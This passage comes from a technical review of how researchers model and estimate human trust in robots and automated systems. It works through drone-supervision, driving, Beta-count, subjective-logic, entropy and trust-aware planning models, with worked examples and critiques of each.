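The result is the starting point for the next window. Engineers call this filtering, because it uses only evidence up to the present. Xu started with all trust levels equally likely, since participants found it hard to rate a robot they had never used. The program divided the trust scale into 300 bins, so the probabilities can form two peaks when the evidence conflicts. This could happen if the drone kept failing while an inattentive supervisor kept pressing "trust gained".

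A fitting program estimated the weights from each person's first five sessions. It alternated between estimating how trust had likely changed over time, given the current weights, and adjusting the weights to fit that estimate.

### One intervention, worked through

A simplified version shows how much a single intervention can reveal about trust. Suppose trust, T, is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 with equal probability, and the chance of intervening is S(2 − 5T). There are no self-reports, and trust doesn't change during the window. The supervisor takes over once.

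| Trust | Probability before | Chance of intervening | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two figures before it, divided by the sum of the three products. Expected trust, the average of the three levels weighted by their probabilities, falls from 0.50 to about 0.35.

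Now suppose the drone is flying over a crowd, and the higher stakes make everyone more likely to intervene. The chance of intervention becomes S(3.5 − 5T), or 0.92, 0.73 and 0.38 at the three trust levels. Because even people with high trust now take over fairly often, an intervention is weaker evidence of low trust, and expected trust falls only to about 0.42. A model that left out the stakes would still give 0.35, which is too low because some of the readiness to intervene comes from the stakes. It would also underestimate trust when the supervisor does not intervene, giving 0.60, as in the ordinary case, instead of 0.67.

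OPTIMo has no term for stakes. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that neither the model nor the experiment accounted for risk, and suggest adding weights for risk and difficulty, along with the operator's self-confidence. The existing term for task changes shows how this could work. In the model fitted to the participant described above, a task change makes intervention almost certain at every level of steady trust, so an intervention at that moment barely alters the trust estimate. A term for stakes could discount interventions in the same way, if the system could measure the stakes. But supervisors respond to the danger they perceive, which is also hidden. Estimating it would require other evidence, such as the answer to a direct question about risk.

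The same participant's weights also show that an intervention may reflect a change in trust more than its level. With steady trust and no task change, the predicted chance of intervening is 99.6 percent when trust is 0.80 and 0.4 percent when it is 0.87, so an intervention suggests that trust is below about 0.84, but not how far below. However, a drop of 0.004 in one window makes an intervention nearly certain even if trust started at its maximum. A designer who took this person's intervention as a sign of low trust could be badly wrong, because it may only mean that trust has just slipped. The steepness of these curves may also be partly due to chance, since they come from about five minutes of one person's behaviour.

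Interventions can also affect trust. In a table-clearing experiment, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that trust tended to stay level or fall slightly after a person intervened. One reason may be that a person who takes over doesn't find out whether the robot would have succeeded, which is the lack of information Gao and Lee described.

### Where the accuracy comes from

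Xu used the weights from each person's first five sessions to predict their ratings after the last five. The comparison included Lee and Moray's equation, fitted either to each person separately or to everyone together. Errors are on the scale from 0 to 1, and large errors count more than small ones.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| OPTIMo, 150-second windows | 0.12 |
| Lee and Moray's equation, fitted to everyone | 0.14 |
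| OPTIMo, 3-second windows | 0.16 |
| Lee and Moray's equation, fitted to each person, with extra performance data | 0.27 |
| Lee and Moray's equation, fitted to each person, with the robot's own failure data | 0.32 |

OPTIMo predicted trust ratings much better than the equation did when fitted to each person separately. Each of those fits had only five ratings from which to learn several weights, while OPTIMo could also learn from the person's interventions and button presses. But the equation fitted to everyone did slightly better than the 3-second version of OPTIMo. It predicted ratings from how well the drone performed, without using any behaviour from the person whose trust it was predicting.

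That equation had an advantage because the simulator measured how often the boundary had left the camera's view, information that a robot in the field would not usually have. Interventions are therefore most useful when a robot can't judge its own performance. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) combined the two approaches by joining Lee and Moray's equation to OPTIMo's network, and added the joint performance of human and robot.

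Self-reports probably account for some of OPTIMo's accuracy too. To test predictions of the ratings, Xu withheld the test sessions' ratings from the model but gave it the button presses, so it was using one kind of self-report to predict another. Totals of the presses alone, counting +1 for trust gained and −1 for trust lost, correlated significantly with the ratings of 8 of the 21 participants. The predictions of each version of OPTIMo did so for 7.

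Among the participants with significant correlations, the average correlation was about 0.9 for both OPTIMo and the simple tally. That average was bound to be high, because each person had only five test ratings, and with five points a correlation must usually reach about 0.8 to be significant. A moderate relationship would usually have failed the test, so the results for the other participants are inconclusive.

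The comparison did not include a version of OPTIMo without interventions, or one without button presses, so it can't show how much each contributed. A separate analysis gives some support for using interventions to infer trust. The share of a session in which participants intervened was strongly related to their ratings (F = 76.2, where larger values mean stronger evidence of a relationship), while the robot's count of failures was only weakly related (F = 3.0, p = 0.08).

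However, this does not show that low trust caused the interventions. If the drone drifts off course without detecting a failure, the supervisor may take over to correct it and also trust it less afterwards. Interventions would then predict ratings because both follow from the same mistake. Interventions are still useful for estimating trust, but they partly reflect the drone's errors. A fairer test would keep those errors the same and see whether people with lower trust intervened more often.

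Xu repeated the test of OPTIMo with 46 people from McGill's computer science school, who had less experience with robots on average. The error in predicting ratings was 0.14, close to the earlier results, but most of these participants also worked in robotics. The model correctly predicted whether people would intervene 73 percent of the time and which button they would press 58 percent of the time. The 73 percent figure is hard to judge without knowing how often people intervened. If they intervened in a quarter of the windows, a model that never predicted an intervention would be right 75 percent of the time.

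### When a person never intervenes

In the simplified model with three levels of trust, one window without an intervention raises expected trust from 0.50 to 0.60. After five such windows it is 0.75, and after ten it is 0.79, close to the maximum of 0.8. With 3-second windows, reaching 0.79 takes half a minute.

This is reasonable if the supervisor is watching closely and decides in each window not to take over. But if the supervisor is reading a message, that single lapse of attention could explain all ten windows, and the calculation wrongly counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence. In the juice plant, operators also disliked switching modes, so their inaction could continue well after trust had fallen.

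The full model can partly allow for this, because v₀ represents each person's general readiness to intervene. But if someone never intervenes during the first five sessions, the fitting program can match that record by making v₀ very low. The data then contain no information about how this person's interventions depend on trust, and further inaction barely changes the estimate. OPTIMo would have to rely almost entirely on the drone's performance and self-reports.

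The greater danger is that a person intervenes during the first sessions but later stops out of boredom or fatigue. The model has learned that this person takes over when trust is low, so it will estimate high trust when the interventions stop. Occasionally asking the person about their trust, or separately checking whether they are still paying attention, would help to reveal the error.

### Drivers: gaze, use and a side task

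Drivers of automated cars may go for long periods without intervening, but their gaze can be tracked the whole time. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a method that estimates drivers' trust from three continuous measures: the share of time they spend looking at a side task, the share of time they leave the automation on, and the rate at which they score points on the side task. The researchers assumed that all three rise with trust.

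Eighty people each completed two drives in a simulator. The car could keep its lane and speed but couldn't steer around stopped vehicles, so it warned the driver to take over. While the car drove itself, participants searched a screen for a letter Q among many Os. Each drive had 12 events. The car warned correctly every time for some participants, but for the others, four of the events were false alarms, missed obstacles or a mixture of the two.

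The model has one equation for trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, and one for each behaviour:

T(k+1) = aT(k) + b₁L(k) + b₂F(k) + b₃M(k) + noise

behaviour(k) = cT(k) + noise

L is 1 when event k is a correct alarm, F is 1 when it is a false alarm, and M is 1 when it is a miss. Each is 0 otherwise. The weight a is the share of trust that carries over, and the b weights give the effect of each kind of event. Each behaviour has its own c, which is how much that behaviour increases with trust.

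The researchers combined these equations with a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking something hidden through noisy measurements, such as an aircraft's position from radar. Like OPTIMo, it predicts and then corrects:

new estimate = prediction + K × (observed behaviour − expected behaviour)

K, the gain, is larger when the prediction is uncertain and the behaviour is a reliable guide to trust. The filter represents the trust estimate as a single bell curve, with an average and a spread. This makes the calculation quick, but unlike OPTIMo, the filter can't represent two competing explanations as separate peaks.

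Suppose the filter predicts that a driver's trust is 60, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that the percentage of time drivers look at the side task equals their trust on average, with the same standard deviation. If the driver looks at the side task 80 percent of the time, the filter estimates trust at 70, midway between the prediction and the gaze measurement, because the two are equally reliable.

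The researchers fitted the weights to 76 drivers and tested their method on the other four, one from each error condition. The typical error was below 10 points for one driver and below 20 for the other three. The estimates often started far from the drivers' reported trust and moved closer with more events, although 12 events were not enough to bring one driver's estimate close. Four people are too few to show how well the method would work for drivers in general.

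The researchers also partly constructed the trust values they treated as correct. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each drive and rated the change in their trust after each event on a five-point scale. The researchers worked backwards from the final questionnaire, counting each step on that scale as 3 points of trust. They chose 3 so that changes would be noticeable but trust would stay between 0 and 100. Other values from 1 to 3 gave similar results.

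The errors can't be compared directly with those for the drone because the tasks, ratings and time intervals all differ. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020) write in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that this problem extends across the field, where researchers build each model for a particular domain and have no common scale for judging accuracy.

The three behaviours also overlap more than the model allows, since it assumes that they vary independently apart from their shared link to trust. Participants could do the side task only while the car was driving itself, so turning off the automation left them less time to look at the task and score points. In the example above, suppose the driver's score also implies a trust of 80 and is as reliable as the gaze. The filter would raise its estimate from 70 to about 73. But if the score was high only because the driver had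 spent more time looking at the task, it adds no new evidence, and the estimate should stay at 70.

Things other than trust also affected the measures. Drivers had to turn off the automation to pass an obstacle, whether or not they trusted it. People who were good at finding Qs scored more points. A bonus of up to 35 dollars for a high score gave participants a reason to let the car drive even if they had doubts. *Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving* describes a filter that estimates trust from driving behaviour in different traffic events, so it doesn't need a side task. Traffic and driving skill would still affect its measures.

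After a false alarm at the eighth event, one driver reported less trust but then looked at the side task more, used the automation more and scored more points, and the estimate of their trust rose. The driver may have misreported their trust, or may have lost some trust but still wanted the points. The three measures cannot distinguish these explanations.

The method also requires the car to detect its own mistakes, because false alarms and misses enter the first equation. The simulator had this information, but a real car cannot detect a miss as it happens; if it had detected the obstacle, it would have warned the driver. The researchers suggest that the car could detect some errors later, when its sensors get a closer view, or ask the driver to confirm them. Until an error is identified, the filter cannot account for it, and only the driver's behaviour can lower the trust estimate.

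## Models that count successes and failures and keep track of uncertainty

OPTIMo and the driver filter each give a range of likely trust levels as well as a single estimate. Other models keep track of uncertainty by counting how often a system has succeeded and failed. Researchers use the word "uncertainty" for three different things. Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicines, and a nurse decides each time whether to send the robot or walk the medicines over.

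| Whose uncertainty | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The world's | Everyone knows the robot completes 90 percent of deliveries, but nobody knows whether it will complete the next one | A better robot |
| The person's, about the system | A nurse who has seen three deliveries can't tell whether the robot completes 70 or 95 percent of them | More experience of the robot |
| The estimator's, about the person | An engineer who has only the robot's logs doesn't know what the nurse thinks of it | Watching the nurse, or asking |

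Lee and See's definition of trust refers to uncertainty in the world. The nurse's uncertainty about the robot and the engineer's uncertainty about the nurse's trust can change separately. After 1,000 deliveries, the nurse may know very well what the robot can do while the engineer still has no idea whether the nurse trusts it. Anyone measuring trust needs to know the engineer's kind of uncertainty, but many counting models calculate one of the other two kinds.

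### Counting with a Beta distribution

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built their model on three findings from earlier experiments. Trust depends on its previous level, failures usually change it more than successes do, and trust settles down as a person gains experience with the same system. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, call these properties continuity, negativity bias and stabilization.

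The model represents trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers. Here α is the weight of a person's good experiences with the robot and β is the weight of the bad ones. Each task changes one of them:

after a success: α(i) = α(i−1) + w_s, and β stays the same

after a failure: β(i) = β(i−1) + w_f, and α stays the same

predicted trust = α ÷ (α + β)

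The weights w_s and w_f differ from person to person, as do the starting values of α and β. (Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues misprint the second rule so that β grows after a success. Failures would then have no effect.)

Suppose a person starts at Beta(2,2), and a success has weight 1 and a failure weight 2.

| Experience so far | Distribution | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(2,2) | 0.50 |
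| Eight successes | Beta(10,2) | 0.83 |
| Eight successes and one failure | Beta(10,4) | 0.71 |

The failure lowers trust by 0.12, whereas a ninth success would have raised it by only 0.01. This imbalance comes partly from the weights and partly from the high starting point, which leaves little room to rise. At Beta(2,10), where trust is 0.17, a success raises it by 0.06 and a failure lowers it by 0.02. The model therefore has a negativity bias at medium and high trust but not at low trust.

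It also settles down. A failure on the very first task would lower trust from 0.50 to 0.33. After 80 successes and 20 failures, one more failure lowers it by only 0.01. If the robot's success rate stays at r, predicted trust approaches

r × w_s ÷ [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f]

With the weights in the example, the trust score settles at 0.54, 0.67 and 0.82 for robots that succeed 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time. Each score is below the robot's success rate, but this is poor calibration only if a trust score of 0.8 is supposed to mean an 80 percent chance of success.

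The model's totals of successes and failures don't record the order of events. A failure followed by eight successes also leads to Beta(10,4), so the model predicts the same trust as when the failure has just happened. The effect of an old fault fades in Lee and Moray's equation, but every event counts permanently in the Beta model, so predicted trust falls slowly when a reliable machine breaks down. After 100 successes in a row, ten failures in a row would lower it only from 0.98 to 0.82. Guo and Yang list as a limitation that their model assumes the machine's ability stays constant.

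Another limitation they list is that every task must be either a success or a failure. Guo and colleagues later allowed a performance score p between 0 and 1. A task then adds w_s × p to α and w_f × (1 − p) to β. In the example, a half-successful task after the failure would lower trust from 0.71 to 0.68, because the failed half counts twice as much as the successful half.

### How well the model predicts ratings

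Guo and Yang tested the model on data that Yang and other colleagues published in 2017. Thirty-nine people each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. They steered the drones with a joystick and checked the drones' images for threats, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automated detector, which was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, alerted them to threats. After every trial they rated their trust, their confidence and how reliable the drones seemed.

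The researchers treated each participant in turn as a new user:

1. They fitted the two starting values and the two weights to the ratings of each of the other 38 people.
2. They used the range of those values as a first guess about the new user.
3. They gave the model the new user's ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that. The fitting program looked for values that matched these ratings without straying too far from the first guess.
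4. Between ratings, the model predicted trust from the drones' successes and failures alone.

The Beta model's average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo. Guo and Yang had removed the interventions from OPTIMo so that all three models would use the same information. The Beta rule therefore describes the effect of performance better than OPTIMo's rule does, at least in this task, but the full version of OPTIMo might still be more accurate than the Beta model.

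The ratings also contributed to the accuracy. The error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Extending the initial run of ratings from 5 trials to 40 made less difference, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068. Since most people's trust levelled off after the early trials, repeating each person's last rating might also have worked quite well, but the comparison didn't include that rule.

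The fitted weights were generally larger for failures than for successes, as the model's second assumption requires. But the model gives false alarms and misses the same weight, even though people have good reason to respond to them differently.

Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three groups. The model closely predicted the trust of "Bayesian decision makers", the trust of "oscillators" swung up and down, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout. One of the two sorting measures was the model's own error, so being in the first group partly means that the model predicted that person's trust well. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same three groups in a new experiment, reported in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. Their disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others and expected less of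 the robot. The groups may therefore reflect real differences between people, which would help a designer choose the model's starting values for a new person.

### Whose uncertainty the curve describes

Beta distributions with the same average can differ in width. Beta(2,2) and Beta(20,20) both have an average of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.08. A natural interpretation is that the narrower curve belongs to a person with more experience, who is surer that the robot is mediocre. On this interpretation, the width measures the person's uncertainty about the system.

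But *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) uses the same two numbers for the robot's belief about the person's trust, so the width would be the robot's uncertainty. The fitting procedure suggests that a narrow curve may instead mean that a person gives steady ratings, whether or not they are sure about the robot. Multiplying the starting values and weights by ten narrows the curves but leaves every predicted trust value unchanged, so only the scatter of the ratings around the predictions can determine the overall size of the starting values and weights.

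This matters if a designer wants to know when to ask the person again. In the example with weights of 1 and 2, the standard deviation falls to 0.04 after 80 successes and 20 failures, even if the person has said and done nothing in that time. If a colleague tells the person about an accident and they come to distrust the robot, the curve will keep narrowing around the wrong value, because each new task adds evidence about the robot and none about the person. A proper measure of the estimator's uncertainty would grow during a long period without new evidence from the person.

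### Subjective logic: giving ignorance its own number

An estimate of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Subjective logic, which Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, developed from an earlier theory of belief and evidence, gives the two cases different descriptions. An opinion about a statement such as "this system will work" has four parts:

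| Part | Meaning | After r successes and s failures |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, b | Support for the statement | r ÷ (r + s + 2) |
| Disbelief, d | Support for its opposite | s ÷ (r + s + 2) |
| Ignorance, u | Weight not yet committed to either | 2 ÷ (r + s + 2) |
| Base rate, a | The probability one would assume without any evidence | Set separately |

Belief, disbelief and ignorance always add up to 1. (Jøsang's own word for ignorance is "uncertainty".) The 2 in the formulas is a conventional choice, which makes all success rates equally likely at the start when the base rate is 0.5. To get a single probability, one shares out the ignorance according to the base rate:

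expected probability = b + a × u

Eight successes and one failure give belief of 0.73, disbelief of 0.09 and ignorance of 0.18. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability of success is 0.82. If most systems from the same manufacturer work well and the base rate is 0.9, the expected probability rises to 0.89. After 80 successes and 10 failures, the two base rates give 0.88 and 0.89, because the base rate is weighted by ignorance, which is now small.

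Every such opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution. With a base rate of 0.5, the opinion in the example is equivalent to Beta(9,2). The opinion form is useful because it shows clearly how much evidence a person has. A person with no experience of the system has an ignorance of 1. For a second person, who has seen 50 successes and 50 failures, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and ignorance is only 0.02. The expected probability is 0.5 for both, but only the first person has good reason to try the system to learn more about it. An observer who saw only that the first person kept using the system might mistake curiosity for trust.

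*Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) distinguishes several ways an opinion can be uncertain. Two apply here. Vacuity is a lack of evidence, and dissonance is conflicting evidence. More experience will reduce vacuity, but it won't reduce dissonance if the system fails half the time.

### Entropy: trust as certainty about the next action

Computer network engineers have also tried to turn a record of successes into a trust score. In an ad hoc network, devices pass messages along for one another without a central controller, and a faulty or hostile device may drop them. In *Trust Modeling and Evaluation for Ad Hoc Networks*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2004) define one device's trust in another by how certain it is that the other will pass a message on.

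They measure certainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory that is highest when two outcomes are equally likely and zero when one of them is sure to happen. If p is the probability that the device will pass on the next message,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

trust = 1 − H(p) if p is at least 0.5

trust = H(p) − 1 if p is below 0.5

Trust is therefore 1 when the device is sure to pass the message on, −1 when it is sure not to, and 0 when the chances are even. Sun and colleagues estimate p, the probability that the device passes the message on, as (k + 1) ÷ (N + 2) after k successes in N attempts. This is also the mean of the Beta distribution for that record if all success rates were equally likely before the first attempt.

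This estimate was chosen over the plain fraction k ÷ N because 2 successes in 3 attempts should leave more doubt than 2,000 in 3,000. In the first case p is 0.60 and trust is 0.03, and in the second p is 0.67 and trust is 0.08. But trust rises only because the larger record moves p further from one half. With either 1 success in 2 attempts or 1,000 in 2,000, p is 0.5 and trust is 0. The trust score measures how uncertain the outcome of the next message is. Unlike subjective logic, it does not show how much evidence the estimate is based on.

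Trust scores on this scale can be much lower than the probabilities behind them. Eight successes in nine attempts give a probability p of 0.82 but a trust score of only 0.32, and a device that is 90 percent likely to pass on a message scores 0.53. Anyone who compares these scores with people's ratings should first convert the scores back to probabilities.

Sun and colleagues also set rules for second-hand information. In one of their two models, a device multiplies its trust in a neighbour's recommendations by the trust the neighbour reports. Trust therefore never grows as it passes along a chain. For example, values of 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.4. People also learn about machines from one another. *TIP* (2023) extends Guo and Yang's model to teams in which a person's trust in a robot depends partly on their teammates' trust in it.

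### How trust carries over between tasks

Counting successes works only if it is clear which successes are relevant to the task. Someone who has seen a robot pick up a bottle, but never cross a crowded room, probably still has some view of how well it would cross one. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied this with 32 people in two settings: a real robot that picked up objects and moved around a mock apartment, and a self-driving car in virtual reality that parked and drove through traffic.

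In each setting, participants first sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do three of them, watched it succeed or fail twice at other tasks, and then rated the three again. After the household demonstrations, their trust in the task they had watched differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust in a task of the same type, and by 1.78 points from their trust in a task of the other type. The demonstrations also changed their trust in the other type of task, but by less.

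People who saw the car succeed also carried their trust over to easier tasks more readily than to harder ones, with average differences of 1.25 and 2.43 points. Failures seemed to lower trust in harder tasks more than in easier ones, but that result was not statistically significant.

Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about trust in the robot. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks similar to those they had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other type. A general score may therefore be a poor predictor of whether someone will hand over a new kind of job.

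Soh and colleagues modelled these results with a Gaussian process, a method for estimating an unknown quantity in many related cases at once. Each task has a hidden score for how capable the person thinks the robot is at it. The model assumes that similar tasks have similar scores, so evidence about one task also changes the estimates for its neighbours. Similarity is 1 for identical tasks and falls towards 0 as tasks become less alike. For a person who starts with no leaning either way,

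trust in task x = Φ(μ(x) ÷ √(σ² + v(x)))

Here μ(x) is the expected score, v(x) is how unsure the person is of it, and σ² allows for chance in the robot's performance. Φ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When v(x) is large, trust stays closer to 0.5. The model keeps the person's uncertainty, v(x), separate from chance in the robot's performance, σ².

In an example with invented similarities, a person sees the robot try once to pick up a bottle. Both σ² and the starting value of v are 1.

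| Task | Similarity | Trust after a success | Trust after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a bottle | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Pick up a can | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Go to the door | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

This basic version treats easy and hard tasks alike. To represent difficulty, Soh and colleagues tried giving each task its own starting score. Starting the model with a few imaginary past experiences, some good and some bad, worked better. They learned the positions of these experiences from the data. They also built a neural network, which learns its own rule for updating trust, and a hybrid of the two methods.

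The models were tested on people and on tasks left out of the fitting. The table gives average errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.17 is about one point on the seven-point scale.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One trust value for all tasks, updated much as in OPTIMo | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
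| Basic Gaussian process | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Gaussian process with imaginary experiences | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

For new people in the driving setting, the basic Gaussian process did no better than a single trust value, so similarity alone didn't help. The improvement came from adding the imaginary experiences. The hybrid's neural part often made large corrections, which suggests people don't update their trust purely by Bayes' rule.

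The models estimated how similar tasks were from the wording of their descriptions. After the robot steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, one model made reasonable predictions of trust, 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana", but it also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". The descriptions contain no information about what is physically possible, so a designer would need to check such predictions before a robot acted on them.

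### Trust or trustworthiness?

Several of these formulas calculate a system's trustworthiness, meaning how much trust its record warrants. The basic formulas for subjective logic and entropy don't take the particular user into account. If a more suspicious nurse replaces the current one, the formulas still give 0.73, 0.09 and 0.18 for the robot's record.

For some purposes, the designer wants an estimate of an agent's reliability. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses a Beta distribution to judge which robots in a team are supplying reliable information, with no human trust involved. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model from 2007 in which a decision aid estimates its own success rate and its operator's to decide which of them to rely on. Vinanzi and colleagues call a robot's assessment of others "artificial trust" and a person's trust in the robot "natural trust".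 It is a mistake to calculate artificial trust and report it as natural trust.

A score based on a system's record of successes and failures can still predict people's trust ratings well if their trust roughly matches the system's trustworthiness. But it will fail when people trust the system more or less than it deserves, and those are the cases a designer most needs to find. For example, if a nurse trusts a poor robot too much, a formula that calculates how much the nurse should trust it won't show that excess trust.

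Guo and Yang's model is less open to this objection, because they fitted it to each person's ratings. It can represent a disbeliever, whose trust stays low however well the drones perform. But between ratings it responds only to the drones' performance, so it lowers predicted trust after every failure, including any the person missed while looking at the other display. They also fitted the model to self-reports rather than actions, so it doesn't infer trust from behaviour.

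Participants rated the drones' reliability separately from their trust, so the drone data could be used to test which rating the model predicts better. If it predicted the reliability ratings better, that would suggest it describes how people judge a machine's record and leaves out the other parts of trust. The same doubt applies to Soh and colleagues' experiment. Their participants watched demonstrations without relying on the robot or risking anything, so the ratings may be little more than forecasts of its performance.

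### Adding behaviour as evidence

A defender of these models can reply that the record supplies only a first estimate, which behaviour can then correct. This requires a rule for how trust affects action. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) combines a Beta model with such a rule:

chance of accepting the robot's recommendation = t + (1 − t) × q

Here t is the person's trust and q is the chance that they would have chosen the recommended action for their own reasons. The rule predicts behaviour from trust, but we can use Bayes' rule to infer trust from behaviour. Suppose a person accepts a recommendation, and that before this their trust was equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, giving an expected value of 0.60.

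| Chance of choosing the action anyway | Chance of accepting if trust is 0.3 | Chance of accepting if trust is 0.9 | Expected trust after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Acceptance, like other measures of agreement, is good evidence of trust only when the person would probably have chosen differently on their own, so the system also needs an estimate of q.

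*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) infers trust from actions, using a model that treats trust as a hidden state that changes over time. The paper compares the estimated probability of high trust with participants' own ratings from 1 to 10. The median estimate rose with the rating, which is encouraging. But the paper averages both over groups of three trials, which smooths out the short-term changes that a real-time estimate is meant to detect. The median can also rise even when estimates for individuals are far off.

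*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) estimates trust and trustworthiness separately. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. They accepted or rejected each answer and gave four ratings, such as how reliable it seemed. To estimate trust, the program turned the choice and the ratings into two subjective-logic opinions and combined them, giving the choice about 85 percent of the weight. It estimated the chatbot's trustworthiness from the judgements of a researcher who watched and sometimes secretly introduced flaws into the answers. If the two estimates differed by more than a set amount, the program recorded too much trust or too little.

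This makes the two quantities easy to compare, but the comparison is accurate only if both estimates are. The trustworthiness score started at 0.925, which came from the language model's result on a general knowledge test, so the program recorded every participant as trusting the chatbot too little before they had seen any answers. Participants could also see both scores on screen, so the trustworthiness score may have influenced the choices that the program used to estimate their trust.

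The researcher marked the chatbot's performance as having got worse on 25 occasions, and the estimate of human trust didn't change on 16 of them. Some participants may have missed the flaw, which would be a real failure of calibration. Others may have noticed it but still found the answer good enough to accept, as several said they would for open-ended tasks. The program records an acceptance in both cases, so the researcher would have to ask participants whether they had seen the flaw to tell them apart.

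## The table-clearing robot: planning around estimated trust

A robot that can estimate a person's trust can use the estimate to plan its actions. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that does this while clearing a table. (*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* is the longer journal version.) The robot picks up three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, one at a time. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let the robot continue or move the object themselves.

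The team scores points for each object. The last column is calculated from the others and gives the chance of success above which leaving the robot alone scores more points on average than stepping in.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it | Person steps in | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

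Someone who thinks the robot has a 70 percent chance of succeeding with any object should let it take the can but not the glass, so the same trust can lead to different behaviour. The model can account for this because it includes the stakes, which OPTIMo left out.

The robot never dropped anything in these experiments, but participants didn't know that it wouldn't. Every intervention therefore cost the team points.

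### Planning with a hidden state

A Markov decision process is a model for choosing a sequence of actions. It lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward at each step. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the planner can't observe part of the state, so it assigns probabilities to what that part might be.

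Here the visible part of the state is which objects are still on the table, and the hidden part is trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. At each step the robot does three things:

1. It revises the probability of each trust level according to whether the person stepped in, much as OPTIMo does.
2. It adjusts those probabilities for the way trust usually changes after a success or an intervention.
3. It chooses the object that gives the highest expected score over the rest of the task, counting the effect on later trust.

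The third step makes the robot start with low-risk objects. Suppose people let it take a bottle 90 percent of the time, and the glass 40 percent of the time at the start but 70 percent once they have watched it move the bottles. On the first move, reaching for the glass is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points on average and reaching for a bottle is worth 0.9, so a robot that looked only one move ahead would choose the glass. But the glass is worth 2.1 points on average if the robot leaves it until last, so a robot that plans further ahead takes the bottles first, without needing a programmed rule about safe objects.

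Chen and colleagues estimated the actual values from the responses of 76 people online. Each person watched videos of the robot reaching for the five objects, decided each time whether to step in, and then answered four questions about trust.

### Two experiments

In the main online experiment, 101 people worked with the trust-planning robot and 100 with a comparison robot, whose model assumed that interventions don't depend on trust. Another 20 people worked with a real robot, ten in each group. The trust-planning robot cleared the bottles first and the glass last. The comparison robot took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles.

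| Trust-planning robot against comparison robot | Online (201 people) | Real robot (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on the can | 54% lower | 100% lower |
| Interventions on the glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |
| Team score | Higher (p = 0.006) | Higher (p = 0.004) |

With ten people in each group and one glass per person, a fall of 71 percent must mean seven interventions against two.

The comparison robot was easy to beat. It planned as if people's interventions didn't depend on trust, so the order of the objects made little difference in its calculations. Its planning method favoured earlier rewards by 1 percent per step, which was enough to put the glass first, the worst place for it when people start out wary. The experiments are good evidence that starting with safe objects works better than starting with risky ones. However, a fixed rule of "bottles first, glass last" would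 probably have done as well without estimating anyone's trust, and Chen and colleagues did not test such a rule.

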